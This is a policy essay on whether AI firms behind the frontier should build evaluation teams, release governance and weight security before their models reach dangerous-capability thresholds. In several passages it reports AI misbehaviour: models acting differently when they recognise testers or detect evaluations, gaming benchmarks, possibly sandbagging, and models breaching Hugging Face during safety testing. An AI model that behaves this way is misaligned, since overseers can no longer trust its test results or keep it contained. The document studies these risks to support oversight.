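# Whether AI firms should build safety processes before their models require them

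## Safety processes, capability thresholds and the firms behind the frontier

An AI safety framework is a policy that sets out how a company training large AI models will find and limit catastrophic risks from them, such as help with making a biological weapon or automated attacks on critical infrastructure. The company's safety process is the people, routines and authority it uses to carry out that policy. A company can publish a framework and still have very little of this process in place.

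Safety frameworks were developed around the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Many developers are trailing firms (some writers say "sub-frontier"), whose best models are less capable than those at the frontier. A trailing firm can hire evaluators, give somebody the power to stop a release and harden its security now, while its models probably can't do much harm, or it can leave that work until one of its models comes close to being dangerous.

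### How a safety framework works

Firms begin by identifying a risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they usually do this through threat modeling, a method developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security work. Analysts start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the help an attacker would need from a model. They also start with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The aim is to turn a broad concern into a specific scenario with a specific attacker.

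Next, the firm sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of published frameworks by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, gives examples. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Magic, a firm that builds coding models, set part of its cyberattack threshold at a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold.

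The frontier moves with the leading firms, but a capability threshold is mostly fixed. If the leading firms pass a threshold this year, a firm one year behind may pass it next year while still trailing them, so being behind does not guarantee safety.

Firms run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Several start with cheap automated tests and use more thorough methods only if the results are inconclusive. These methods include trials in which non-experts attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in weapons work, one group with the model's help and one without. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps. Firms run such tests before release, and many also run them during training and after release, because new tools or further training can make an existing model more capable.

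If a model reaches a threshold, the firm applies safeguards to reduce the risk. To limit how people can use the model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and watch for misuse. Other safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to stop refusing, so METR treats the limits on use as effective only while the developer keeps the weights to itself.

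Crossing a capability threshold doesn't prevent a firm from releasing a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a separate test for that decision: whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, the firm may delay the model, restrict it, or stop training it further. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger protections that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody create biological weapons. That is a much lower bar for adding protections than proof that the models would help.

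### What a firm would have to build

An evaluation team needs test sets, experts in the relevant dangers, and skill at drawing out a model's full ability.

Test sets are the easiest of these to get because researchers have published a fair number. One, BioLP-Bench, covers biological laboratory protocols. METR collected reference scores for its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for trailing firms. The average human expert scored 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, OpenAI's o1 model 33% and the older GPT-4o 20%. A small firm can run the same test to see roughly how its model compares. It is harder to judge from the score how much a model would help someone make an actual weapon, and METR calls simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy for risky abilities. Firms need domain experts to write better questions and judge long answers, and they often look outside for them, as xAI did when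 it worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, takes the most skill. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions will score badly on a weapons test even if it knows the answers, so evaluators retrain a copy to stop refusing. They also refine the prompts, connect the model to tools such as a code interpreter, and sometimes set several copies to work together. If they do this badly, they will underestimate the model, and a capable attacker may later get more out of it than they did. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

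METR found promises of this kind in only seven of the twelve frameworks it compared. The five without one came from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a team trained on last year's methods needs to learn newer ones.

The governance body needs a named decision-maker, a way for bad news to reach that person, and the power to delay a release. Firms have assigned the decision-making role differently. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final judgment on whether a product is ready to the chief scientist. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, set up a four-member board of its general counsel and three officers responsible for AI or technology risk.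 Magic's policy is a simple example of how to report bad news. If engineers see a model pass a set score on coding tests, they must immediately tell the firm's leadership and its board of directors.

The published arrangements look weakest on the power to delay a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group. It also describes Google DeepMind as unclear about which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the three highest-graded companies in the index, and a trailing firm that copied their committees would also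 copy this weakness.

Securing a model's weights against theft involves encrypting them, limiting access to a small group of staff, logging what those staff do, monitoring for intrusions, and paying outside specialists to try to break in. The measures a firm needs depend on whom it expects to keep out. G42 has four security levels. The lowest involves no new measures, the second should make theft by criminals or other malicious groups highly unlikely, and the top two should withstand concerted, state-backed attempts.

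The highest security levels may be beyond any single company. Google DeepMind recommends a very high level of security for models that could fully automate its own AI research, and says the frontier AI field as a whole must take this on. For a small firm, the lower levels are ordinary good practice in information security, and most of them also protect customer data and trade secrets.

### From one policy to twelve

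Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modeled the policy's graded levels on the rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities not yet of practical use. Level 3 began with models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not yet written the measures for level 4 but committed to doing so before its models reached level 3. It credited ARC Evals, now METR, with originating the broader approach.

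OpenAI followed with a first version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023. That October, while preparing the first international summit on AI safety, the British government gathered the emerging practices into a guide, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). The guide lists seven practices for managing risk as models grow more capable. They include setting risk thresholds in advance, committing beforehand to safeguards for each one, and preparing to pause if those safeguards aren't in place.

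Frameworks spread beyond the leading firms after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They promised to publish frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025 and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not bring below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

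By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows nothing published by six of the remaining eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai (Zhipu's new name), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it told Mistral to publish a full one.

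Firms keep revising their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023 and four from February to May 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A trailing firm that copies a leader's framework may see the leader rewrite it within months.

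### What a trailing firm owes today

Frameworks make duties depend on capability, so a firm with weaker models may have very few duties for now. This was deliberate from the start. When Anthropic published its policy, the level 2 measures that applied to its models were largely the standards it already followed, and it told customers that current uses of its products would not change. The British guide states more directly that responsible capability scaling, its name for the threshold approach, is not designed for "lower capability or non-frontier AI systems".

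The Seoul commitments also apply only to frontier AI. Their closing definition, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes this as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a signatory whose best model is a year behind has promised to publish a framework but has no model that the other commitments cover. European law sets its threshold mainly by the amount of computing used in training (METR, 2026).

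Two of the trailing firms wrote the dependence into their own policies. Magic's trigger is a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability. Once a model exceeds it at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the evaluations aren't ready, Magic must halt development. The trigger was fairly high when Magic chose it. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of mid-2024, scored 48.8% on one set of the test's problems, according to METR's template. Magic's policy therefore left most of the work of building safety processes until its models had roughly caught up with that generation.

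G42 presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public tests than another organization's model that evaluators have already found to be definitively below that threshold. This saves a trailing firm a lot of expensive testing, but it also makes the firm depend on the quality of other organizations' evaluations and on a supply of models found to be below the threshold. As the leading firms' new models stop meeting that condition, G42 has to compare its own model with older ones.

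How much safety work a trailing firm should do also depends on what it compares its model with. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A firm can use a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does when it measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, or it can count only the risk its model adds to what is already on the market. With a fixed baseline, a trailing firm has to do just as much even if better models are already on sale. If only added risk counts, it may have to do almost nothing, since an attacker could use a stronger model. The Forum warns that this second approach can let risk rise gradually across the industry, because each new model looks harmless compared with the last.

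### The timing question

This matters because trailing firms are not far from the thresholds. Late in 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That same year, the three leading developers could no longer rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

Whether a firm can wait to build a safety process depends on its preparation time, the months from deciding to build the process until it works, and its warning time, the months from a clear sign that a capability threshold is near until a model crosses it. If warning time is reliably longer than preparation time, the firm can wait without losing anything. If it is shorter, a firm that waited will have to choose between halting its work and releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

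A firm can build safety processes before its models require them. This makes most sense if preparation is slow or warnings are unreliable. Anthropic made a similar point about its own position at the frontier in 2023, when it wrote that its level 3 measures would need "intense research and engineering effort to comply with in time".

A firm behind the frontier can instead wait until its models require safety processes. The argument for waiting is that money and staff are scarce, methods built today may not suit the models of two years from now, and learning from the leaders' experience will cost less than repeating it. Bengio and colleagues, writing in 2026 for governments rather than firms, recognize a similar danger, that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. But they also warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

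A firm can also build its safety processes in stages, as in METR's template for trailing firms. Under the template, a named person or team starts running low-cost tests at once and sends the chief executive forecasts of when the firm's models may reach a threshold. The expensive measures take effect when a model passes a set score. METR offers the template as an illustration and does not recommend it as policy.

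The Frontier Model Forum argues that tying safeguards to triggers avoids both premature investment and harmful delay. That is true only if a firm can finish building the safeguards between the trigger and the threshold.

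## The case for building safety processes early

The case for starting now rests on a doubt that a firm could finish its safeguards between a trigger and a threshold. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety processes mature slowly. A firm needs people, skills, reference data and internal authority, and extra money speeds these up only a little.
2. Warning is short. A firm may learn that its model is near a capability threshold only shortly before the model crosses it, or afterward.
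3. A firm that isn't ready at that point will either release the model anyway or stall while it builds what it lacks.
4. Starting early costs little compared with either outcome.

The conclusion is that a trailing firm should start building a safety process while its models are still too weak to need one. This depends on all four premises. For example, if a firm could buy a working process in a month, having little warning wouldn't matter much.

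Most supporters make only part of the argument for building safety processes early. The UK government's 2023 guide comes closest to a general statement of it. Its threshold approach is meant to let companies prepare for more dangerous risks "before they occur". It also suggests setting buffer thresholds below the level of real concern, so that a fast-improving model doesn't overshoot that level. However, the guide doesn't extend this reasoning to firms with less advanced models.

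The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade every company against the same absolute standards, however capable its models are. In July 2026 they gave each of the three leading firms a C+ for risk assessment, gave xAI a D-, and failed Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and told the company to "build a substantial safety team". Their recommendations address what these firms lack today, not how soon their models will be dangerous. The premise that safety processes mature slowly comes mainly from people who evaluate AI models for a living.

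### Too few evaluators

In August 2026 METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year for open positions. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but that the supply of talent limited its growth, according to 金融界's Chinese summary of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

Lawmakers want independent organizations to check AI companies, but Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that these organizations face the same shortage. Too few people have the right skills, and training more may take longer than many realize. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

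New laws are also adding to the demand. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for the organizations that employ evaluators and the other creating a registry of them.

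A good audit team also needs many kinds of expert. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

A trailing firm that starts hiring when its model nears a threshold will be competing for staff with METR, the leading developers and every auditor set up because of these laws. Several trailing firms could also reach the same threshold around the same time and need the same biosecurity specialists. A firm that starts two years earlier can also hire a biologist or machine learning graduate who has never run a dangerous-capability evaluation, and let them learn on the job. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see universities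 as the obvious place to find such people, since many academic researchers already have much of the technical skill and need only some extra training.

Most of this evidence is about independent auditors, and the people who report a shortage of evaluators tend to work for organizations that are trying to hire them. The evidence probably applies to in-house teams too, because they hire from the same pool. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports, for example, that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. The shortage may also ease. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, told Irwin that staffing strong audits wouldn't be "an insurmountable challenge", though it would take a concerted effort. If that effort succeeds, a firm that waits will find it easier to hire than it would now.

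### What a team learns from weak models

Hiring evaluators is only part of the delay, because they learn much of their skill by running tests and seeing them fail. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that Cisco, a networking company, had to write its own benchmark for its security models because existing ones couldn't measure them properly. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios about a client that wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A team that runs into a problem like this a month before a release has very little time to work around it.

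Other failures are subtle. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Before answering, older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning traces that they recognized the person. Newer models do not, so the behavior is harder to catch. Evaluators who worked with the older models could see the problem in the traces and would know to look for it later.

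Barnes made a related point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on AI risk. Evaluators needn't worry much that a model is deliberately playing down its abilities if it can do only a little thinking outside the text they read, but they have more reason to worry once it can reason at length out of their sight. The scores of a trailing firm's weaker models are therefore easier to trust, and those models may be better to practice on than the ones the firm will eventually need to test.

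Those scores are useful later as baselines. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 interview with Barnes, gives an example. At the time, AI models had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human expert an hour. Seven months earlier that length was about 30 minutes, and seven months before that it was 15. From the one-hour figure alone, a firm could learn very little about when to expect trouble. With the two earlier points, it can see a doubling every seven months. If it set a threshold at eight-hour tasks, three doublings away, it could expect models to reach that threshold in about 21 months. The pace may change, but the firm would notice if it kept measuring.

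A firm can borrow some baselines, such as the published scores for human experts and older models that METR collected, but it needs its own earlier results to tell how much of a new model's higher score comes from better testing. Suppose a new model scores 45% on a weapons-related test and the previous model scored 30%. Part of the rise may come from better prompts and tools, which the team can check by retesting the old model with them, if the firm has kept it. If the old model now scores 40%, most of the apparent rise came from better testing. The team also underestimated the old model, which is worth finding out while that model is harmless.

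### Authority before the costly decision

Even a reliable test result has no effect if nobody can act on it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking breached thresholds to release decisions, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding.

A firm can write such a procedure in an afternoon, but getting people to respect it takes longer, and advocates of starting early say a firm should do that while little is at stake. If a risk officer holds back a minor update for three days because a test is missing, and the chief executive backs the officer despite the sales team's complaints, everyone learns that the rule will be enforced. If the officer first uses the power on the firm's most important launch in years, with investors watching, executives who have never accepted a small delay will probably look for a way around this one.

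The UK guide recommends making triggers specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. A firm can check this in advance by giving a few managers the results from an existing model and asking each separately what the policy requires. If they disagree, the firm can rewrite the trigger before any money depends on the answer.

This part of the argument has less evidence than the part about hiring. Small decisions could plausibly build authority for large ones, but authority can also weaken. The four leading firms that retreated from their pledges to pause already had frameworks. The institute's reviewers said those retreats had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

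### Security and cheap mistakes

A firm needs to have security in place before tests show that a model is dangerous, because by then somebody may already have copied the weights. The UK guide recommends assessing risk before development as well as before release because a high-risk model can do harm through a leak or theft even if the firm never sells it.

Security is also easier to design into a system than to add later. A startup might keep its model weights on a shared drive that forty engineers can open, with its training and customer-facing software both reading from that drive. While the firm is small, it can move the weights to a restricted server and have other programs send requests to that server. Two years later, dozens of internal tools may depend on the shared drive, and the firm would have to rewrite them while keeping its product running. It also might not know who had copied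 the weights in the meantime.

The same goes for the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which firms test models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during safety testing. OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers, so the incident shows that starting early doesn't prevent every failure. But it also shows why a firm would want to make its mistakes with weaker models. If a model can't exploit a hole in its sandbox, an engineer who reads the logs can fix the hole without anyone outside being harmed, whereas a more capable model may escape through it.

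The breach is also relevant to the premise that firms will have little warning. A firm that plans to have its safety processes ready by release may be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects that a capable model with the wrong goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. For a trailing firm, that makes the deadline earlier by however long it uses a model internally before selling it.

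### Ship anyway or stall

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the institute's reviewers, gives the bluntest version of the premise that unready firms will release their models. He wrote in July 2026 that companies have backed away from promises to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This fits Axios's reporting, in which some outside testers said they were getting days to study a model before release instead of weeks.

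Both statements are about the leading firms. Whether they apply to trailing firms depends on those firms' incentives, which if anything look worse than the leaders'. A trailing firm that finally has a competitive model loses a lot by delaying its release for six months, because by then the model may no longer be competitive. It may also tell itself that its model adds little risk because stronger ones are already on sale.

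A firm whose safety processes aren't ready could instead delay its release. According to the summary of Barnes's interview, AI companies may have to slow their releases if too few researchers are available to evaluate new models in time. A delay may not be bad for the public, and many people who worry about AI would welcome it, but the firm would lose out. The argument therefore gives the public a reason to want early preparation if unready firms would release their models anyway, and gives a firm's investors a reason if the firm would delay.

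### How small is the early cost?

The weakest of the four premises is that early preparation is cheap, and the evidence that safety processes mature slowly counts against it. If evaluators are so scarce that METR offers half a million dollars a year, a trailing firm would have to pay a lot for them too. Cyber tests can also require software flaws that are expensive to obtain and a lot of computing power.

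Hiring early also draws experienced people away from safety work elsewhere. An experienced evaluator who joins a firm with fairly harmless models is no longer testing the most dangerous ones. If every trailing firm recruited at once, the field might get less safety from the same number of people. Brundage and colleagues warn that demand for audits can exceed supply and encourage auditors to cut corners, and in-house teams could face the same problem.

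The premise is more plausible for a modest start. One or two people can run public tests on each new model, keep the results, restrict access to the weights and rehearse a release decision. This brings most of the benefits described above because the firm starts learning and recording baselines, and it need not take anyone away from METR if the firm trains its own staff. But the argument doesn't show that a full program, with uplift trials and defenses against foreign intelligence services, would be cheap for a firm that doesn't yet need one.

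### Buying evaluation from outside

A skeptic could argue that because evaluators are scarce, a trailing firm should use outside specialists instead of employing its own. Specialists who test many companies' models learn faster than an in-house team and have less reason to want a model to pass. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. A shared service may also be coming. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.

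Outside evaluation is worth having, but it is in short supply for the same reason that hiring is hard. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. This happens even at leading developers, whose models evaluators most want to study. A trailing firm may have to wait longer for an evaluation or accept a less thorough one. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations lack critical components, such as a measure of how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

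Access is another problem. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the outside team that tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI couldn't retrain the model and never saw the version that was released. The team, which later became METR, says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything. A trailing firm eager for help could give more access, which is a fair point in favor of buying, but the leading firms have been slow to open up even after promising to. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judges that the program falls short of the pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot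 much more restrictive than Altman had described.

Even if outside evaluators had full access, the firm would still have to do most of the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how the company responds to worrying behavior. Outsiders can assess these procedures, but somebody inside the firm has to run them. Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If a firm has no safety staff, auditors will have hardly anyone to talk to.

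A firm also cannot easily buy authority by hiring outside evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because it has too few staff and partly because Anthropic could revoke any powers it granted. A paying client has even more influence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar payment that depends on the findings and ask companies to use several evaluation organizations with different expertise. Those conditions would make outside evaluation more credible, but also harder for a small firm to arrange.

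A trailing firm can sensibly buy specialist tests and a second opinion, but it still needs a few people who understand the results, can secure its model weights and have the authority to delay a release.

### Firms that may never reach a threshold

Many trailing firms will run out of money, specialize or stop training large models before any of their models becomes dangerous. Preparing early for catastrophic risk may do little for these firms. Similarly, an evaluator interviewed in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* wasn't concerned about models smaller than GPT-4 and wanted close checks only on models significantly more capable than it.

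But a general-purpose developer that still can't match GPT-4, which came out in 2023, is very far behind. The definition of the frontier has also widened. Brundage and colleagues count any model no more than a year behind the best as a frontier system, and recommend a basic level of outside audit for all such systems. They also worry that an accident at one careless company can damage trust in the whole industry.

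For the remaining firms, the decision depends on odds and costs. In an invented example, a firm estimates a one in five chance of reaching a threshold in the next three years, and expects that arriving unready would cost it $50 million in delayed sales. Its expected loss is $10 million. A $2 million program that would prevent a third of that loss saves about $3.3 million, so it is worth buying. If the chance of reaching a threshold is one in fifty, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the program isn't worth buying on financial grounds alone. Counting the possible harm to the public would strengthen the case for early preparation at either probability, but a firm under pressure may not count it.

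The calculation also overstates the loss if the firm never reaches a threshold, because it treats the whole program as wasted. Basic security is useful in any case, and customers may ask for test results. So a firm trying to build ever more capable general-purpose models has good reason to make a modest start now, though a firm that adapts other companies' models to answer customer service emails probably doesn't.

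## The case for waiting until models require them

Even a modest start could go wrong if a firm builds the wrong things or picks up habits it later has to unlearn. Besides saving money, waiting may therefore lead to a better safety process, because the firm would build it for a model that has problems to find.

Five arguments support waiting. Nobody knows yet what a good safety process will have to contain, so a firm that builds one early will have to rebuild it. Staff who prepare for hypothetical dangers have less time for the harms their models already cause. While a model is harmless, people can judge a safety team only by its documents. The leading firms publish their methods, so a firm that waits can copy them with less work than inventing its own. Rules introduced before anyone needs them damage the reputation of safety work.

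Different people hold different parts of this case. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, comes close to making the argument about present harms. Researchers at METR and Oxford describe how unsettled the science is, without concluding that firms should wait. The arguments about documents and bad rules draw on work by sociologists and workplace-safety researchers, most of whom weren't writing about AI.

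### Building before anyone knows what to build

Existing standards give a firm little guidance on what to build. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and cover systems that do one narrow task. The paper finds no stable scientific consensus on the newer models, and reports that the safety practices now emerging at AI firms often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. A trailing firm that built a full process today would have to guess which of these practices will last.

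Leading firms keep rewriting their frameworks, and sample frameworks change too. METR (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical frontier developer, drawing mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It replaced a version that followed the code's third draft.

Methods are especially unsettled for loss of control, the danger that AI systems undermine or escape human authority. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says "nascent" is a generous word for the science of this risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to seize control. Firms report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but a model may score well only because training taught it to game them. Cotra worries that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing"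 firms' safety claims is premature, because the claims are still too imprecise to confirm or refute.

Cotra doesn't argue for delay, though a trailing firm could take Cotra's position as permission to wait. Cotra thinks it is too early to certify that a firm is safe, but wants firms and outside investigators to produce far more evidence now about the risk and how well firms are managing it. In the meantime, Cotra says, firms should manage their own safety as well as they can and slow down where they need to.

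Unsettled science may even be a reason to start practicing. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of the problems they list are visible only because people have already made substantial progress in those areas. They class other problems as shortcomings in implementation, where experts broadly agree on what to do but firms still do it badly, and better science won't fix those. A firm that tries a published test on its own model may discover, for example, that its scoring software counts refusals as wrong answers. It can learn this long before anyone agrees on the right threshold.

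A trailing firm's evaluators can't learn much about loss of control from a model too weak to plan an escape. Some early work will also be wasted. A team that builds all its tests around single questions and answers will have to start again when its models work alone on a computer for hours. That is a good reason to delay writing detailed procedures, but a much weaker reason to delay keeping two people in practice or restricting access to the model weights, which requires no science of evaluation.

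### Present harms and hypothetical ones

Cohere's customers use its models for tasks such as customer support and searching financial records. In its first framework, Cohere (2025) rates some possible harms by how likely and how severe they would be in a business setting. It gives high ratings on both counts to the harm of a model putting some groups of applicants at a disadvantage when it summarizes résumés for hiring managers. It rates help with malware as high to very high in severity but low in likelihood, since employers usually control what their staff may do with company software.

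If a firm has four safety staff and assigns one of them to weapons testing, it gives up a quarter of the hours it could spend on problems like the résumé one. Job applicants may already be losing out because of that problem, while the weapons risk from a weak model is close to zero.

Cohere also criticizes the evidence on catastrophic risks, saying that studies often lack a clear account of how a threat would unfold. It argues that research on biological weapons looks at access to information but leaves out the other steps an attacker must complete, and doesn't systematically compare AI models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore limits its assurance work, the tests meant to show that its safeguards are effective, to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When it announced the framework, Cohere stressed "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers.

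Cohere supports one premise of the case for waiting, that the evidence on catastrophic risk is too immature to guide a firm's safety work. Holden Karnofsky has raised a related concern about leading firms, where he thinks safety frameworks distorted priorities. Cohere's argument is not advice to wait, however. Cohere calls it important to consider future risks, and it already has much of the security that supporters of early preparation recommend. It restricts access to unreleased model weights more tightly than access to its other systems, and it has independent specialists try to break in before significant releases.

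Cohere's premise has weakened since the company published its framework in February 2025. Later that year, the three leading developers took the risk of biological weapons seriously enough to add protections to their new models. Trials with human participants also address part of Cohere's complaint, though they don't cover every step an attacker would have to take.

Cohere's rule for releasing models has a further problem. Cohere considers a model ready to launch when tests show no significant regressions from the previous version. This is a sensible way to catch, for example, a new model that discriminates more than the old one. But if the new model is much better at chemistry, that counts as an improvement, and the rule alone won't reveal the danger. A firm can wait safely only if it can tell when to stop waiting, and it can't tell that by measuring present harms alone.

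### When a safety team's output is its paperwork

Compliance theater is activity that shows an organization is following a rule but doesn't reduce risk. Safety processes may be especially prone to it when a firm builds them early, for reasons that researchers identified in earlier studies of schools, hospitals and building sites.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that modern organizations have so many formal departments and procedures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a responsible organization. The usual explanation had been that they make complicated work more efficient. A company with a safety department looks prudent to courts and investors, and one without looks negligent, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

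Following such rules exactly often interferes with the work. Many organizations respond by decoupling, which means they let what their staff do differ from their formal policy. The policy satisfies outsiders while the staff work as they see fit. Managers then avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies often accept credentials at face value. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe people who act in good faith and assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

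They expected this mostly in organizations whose output is hard to appraise. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to say what a school has produced, so people check whether its teachers have the right certificates. A safety team at a firm with a harmless model is more like the school, because no catastrophe happens whether its work is good or bad. Its managers can count policies, tests and meetings, but they have few results to go by. With a dangerous model they would have more, because they could see whether a filter stops a skilled attacker.

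Bringing in auditors doesn't necessarily help. In the 1990s, when his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Michael Power, then a lecturer in accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in The Independent that Britain had gone too far in extending "a narrow conception of audit" and had let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. He still thought demanding audits were necessary to prevent fraud and waste. But an auditor at a trailing firm has no dangerous model to examine and will probably review documents instead.

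*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", which is what an organization does to manage safety, such as risk assessments and audits, from the "safety of work", which is the actual prevention of injury. It is extremely difficult to show that work is safe, so organizations show evidence of their safety work instead.

In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) explained how this happens. Workers are safer if they have a good environment, the right tools, a safe way of doing the task and other people nearby. A risk assessment helps only if somebody reads it, thinks differently because of it, and then acts differently on site. Inspectors can't watch every site, so they ask for the assessment, and firms write assessments to have something to show them. Provan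 once came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store.

Safety professionals can lose sight of the purpose of their work. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that the safety professionals they studied concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others, and often couldn't state an objective for what they were doing.

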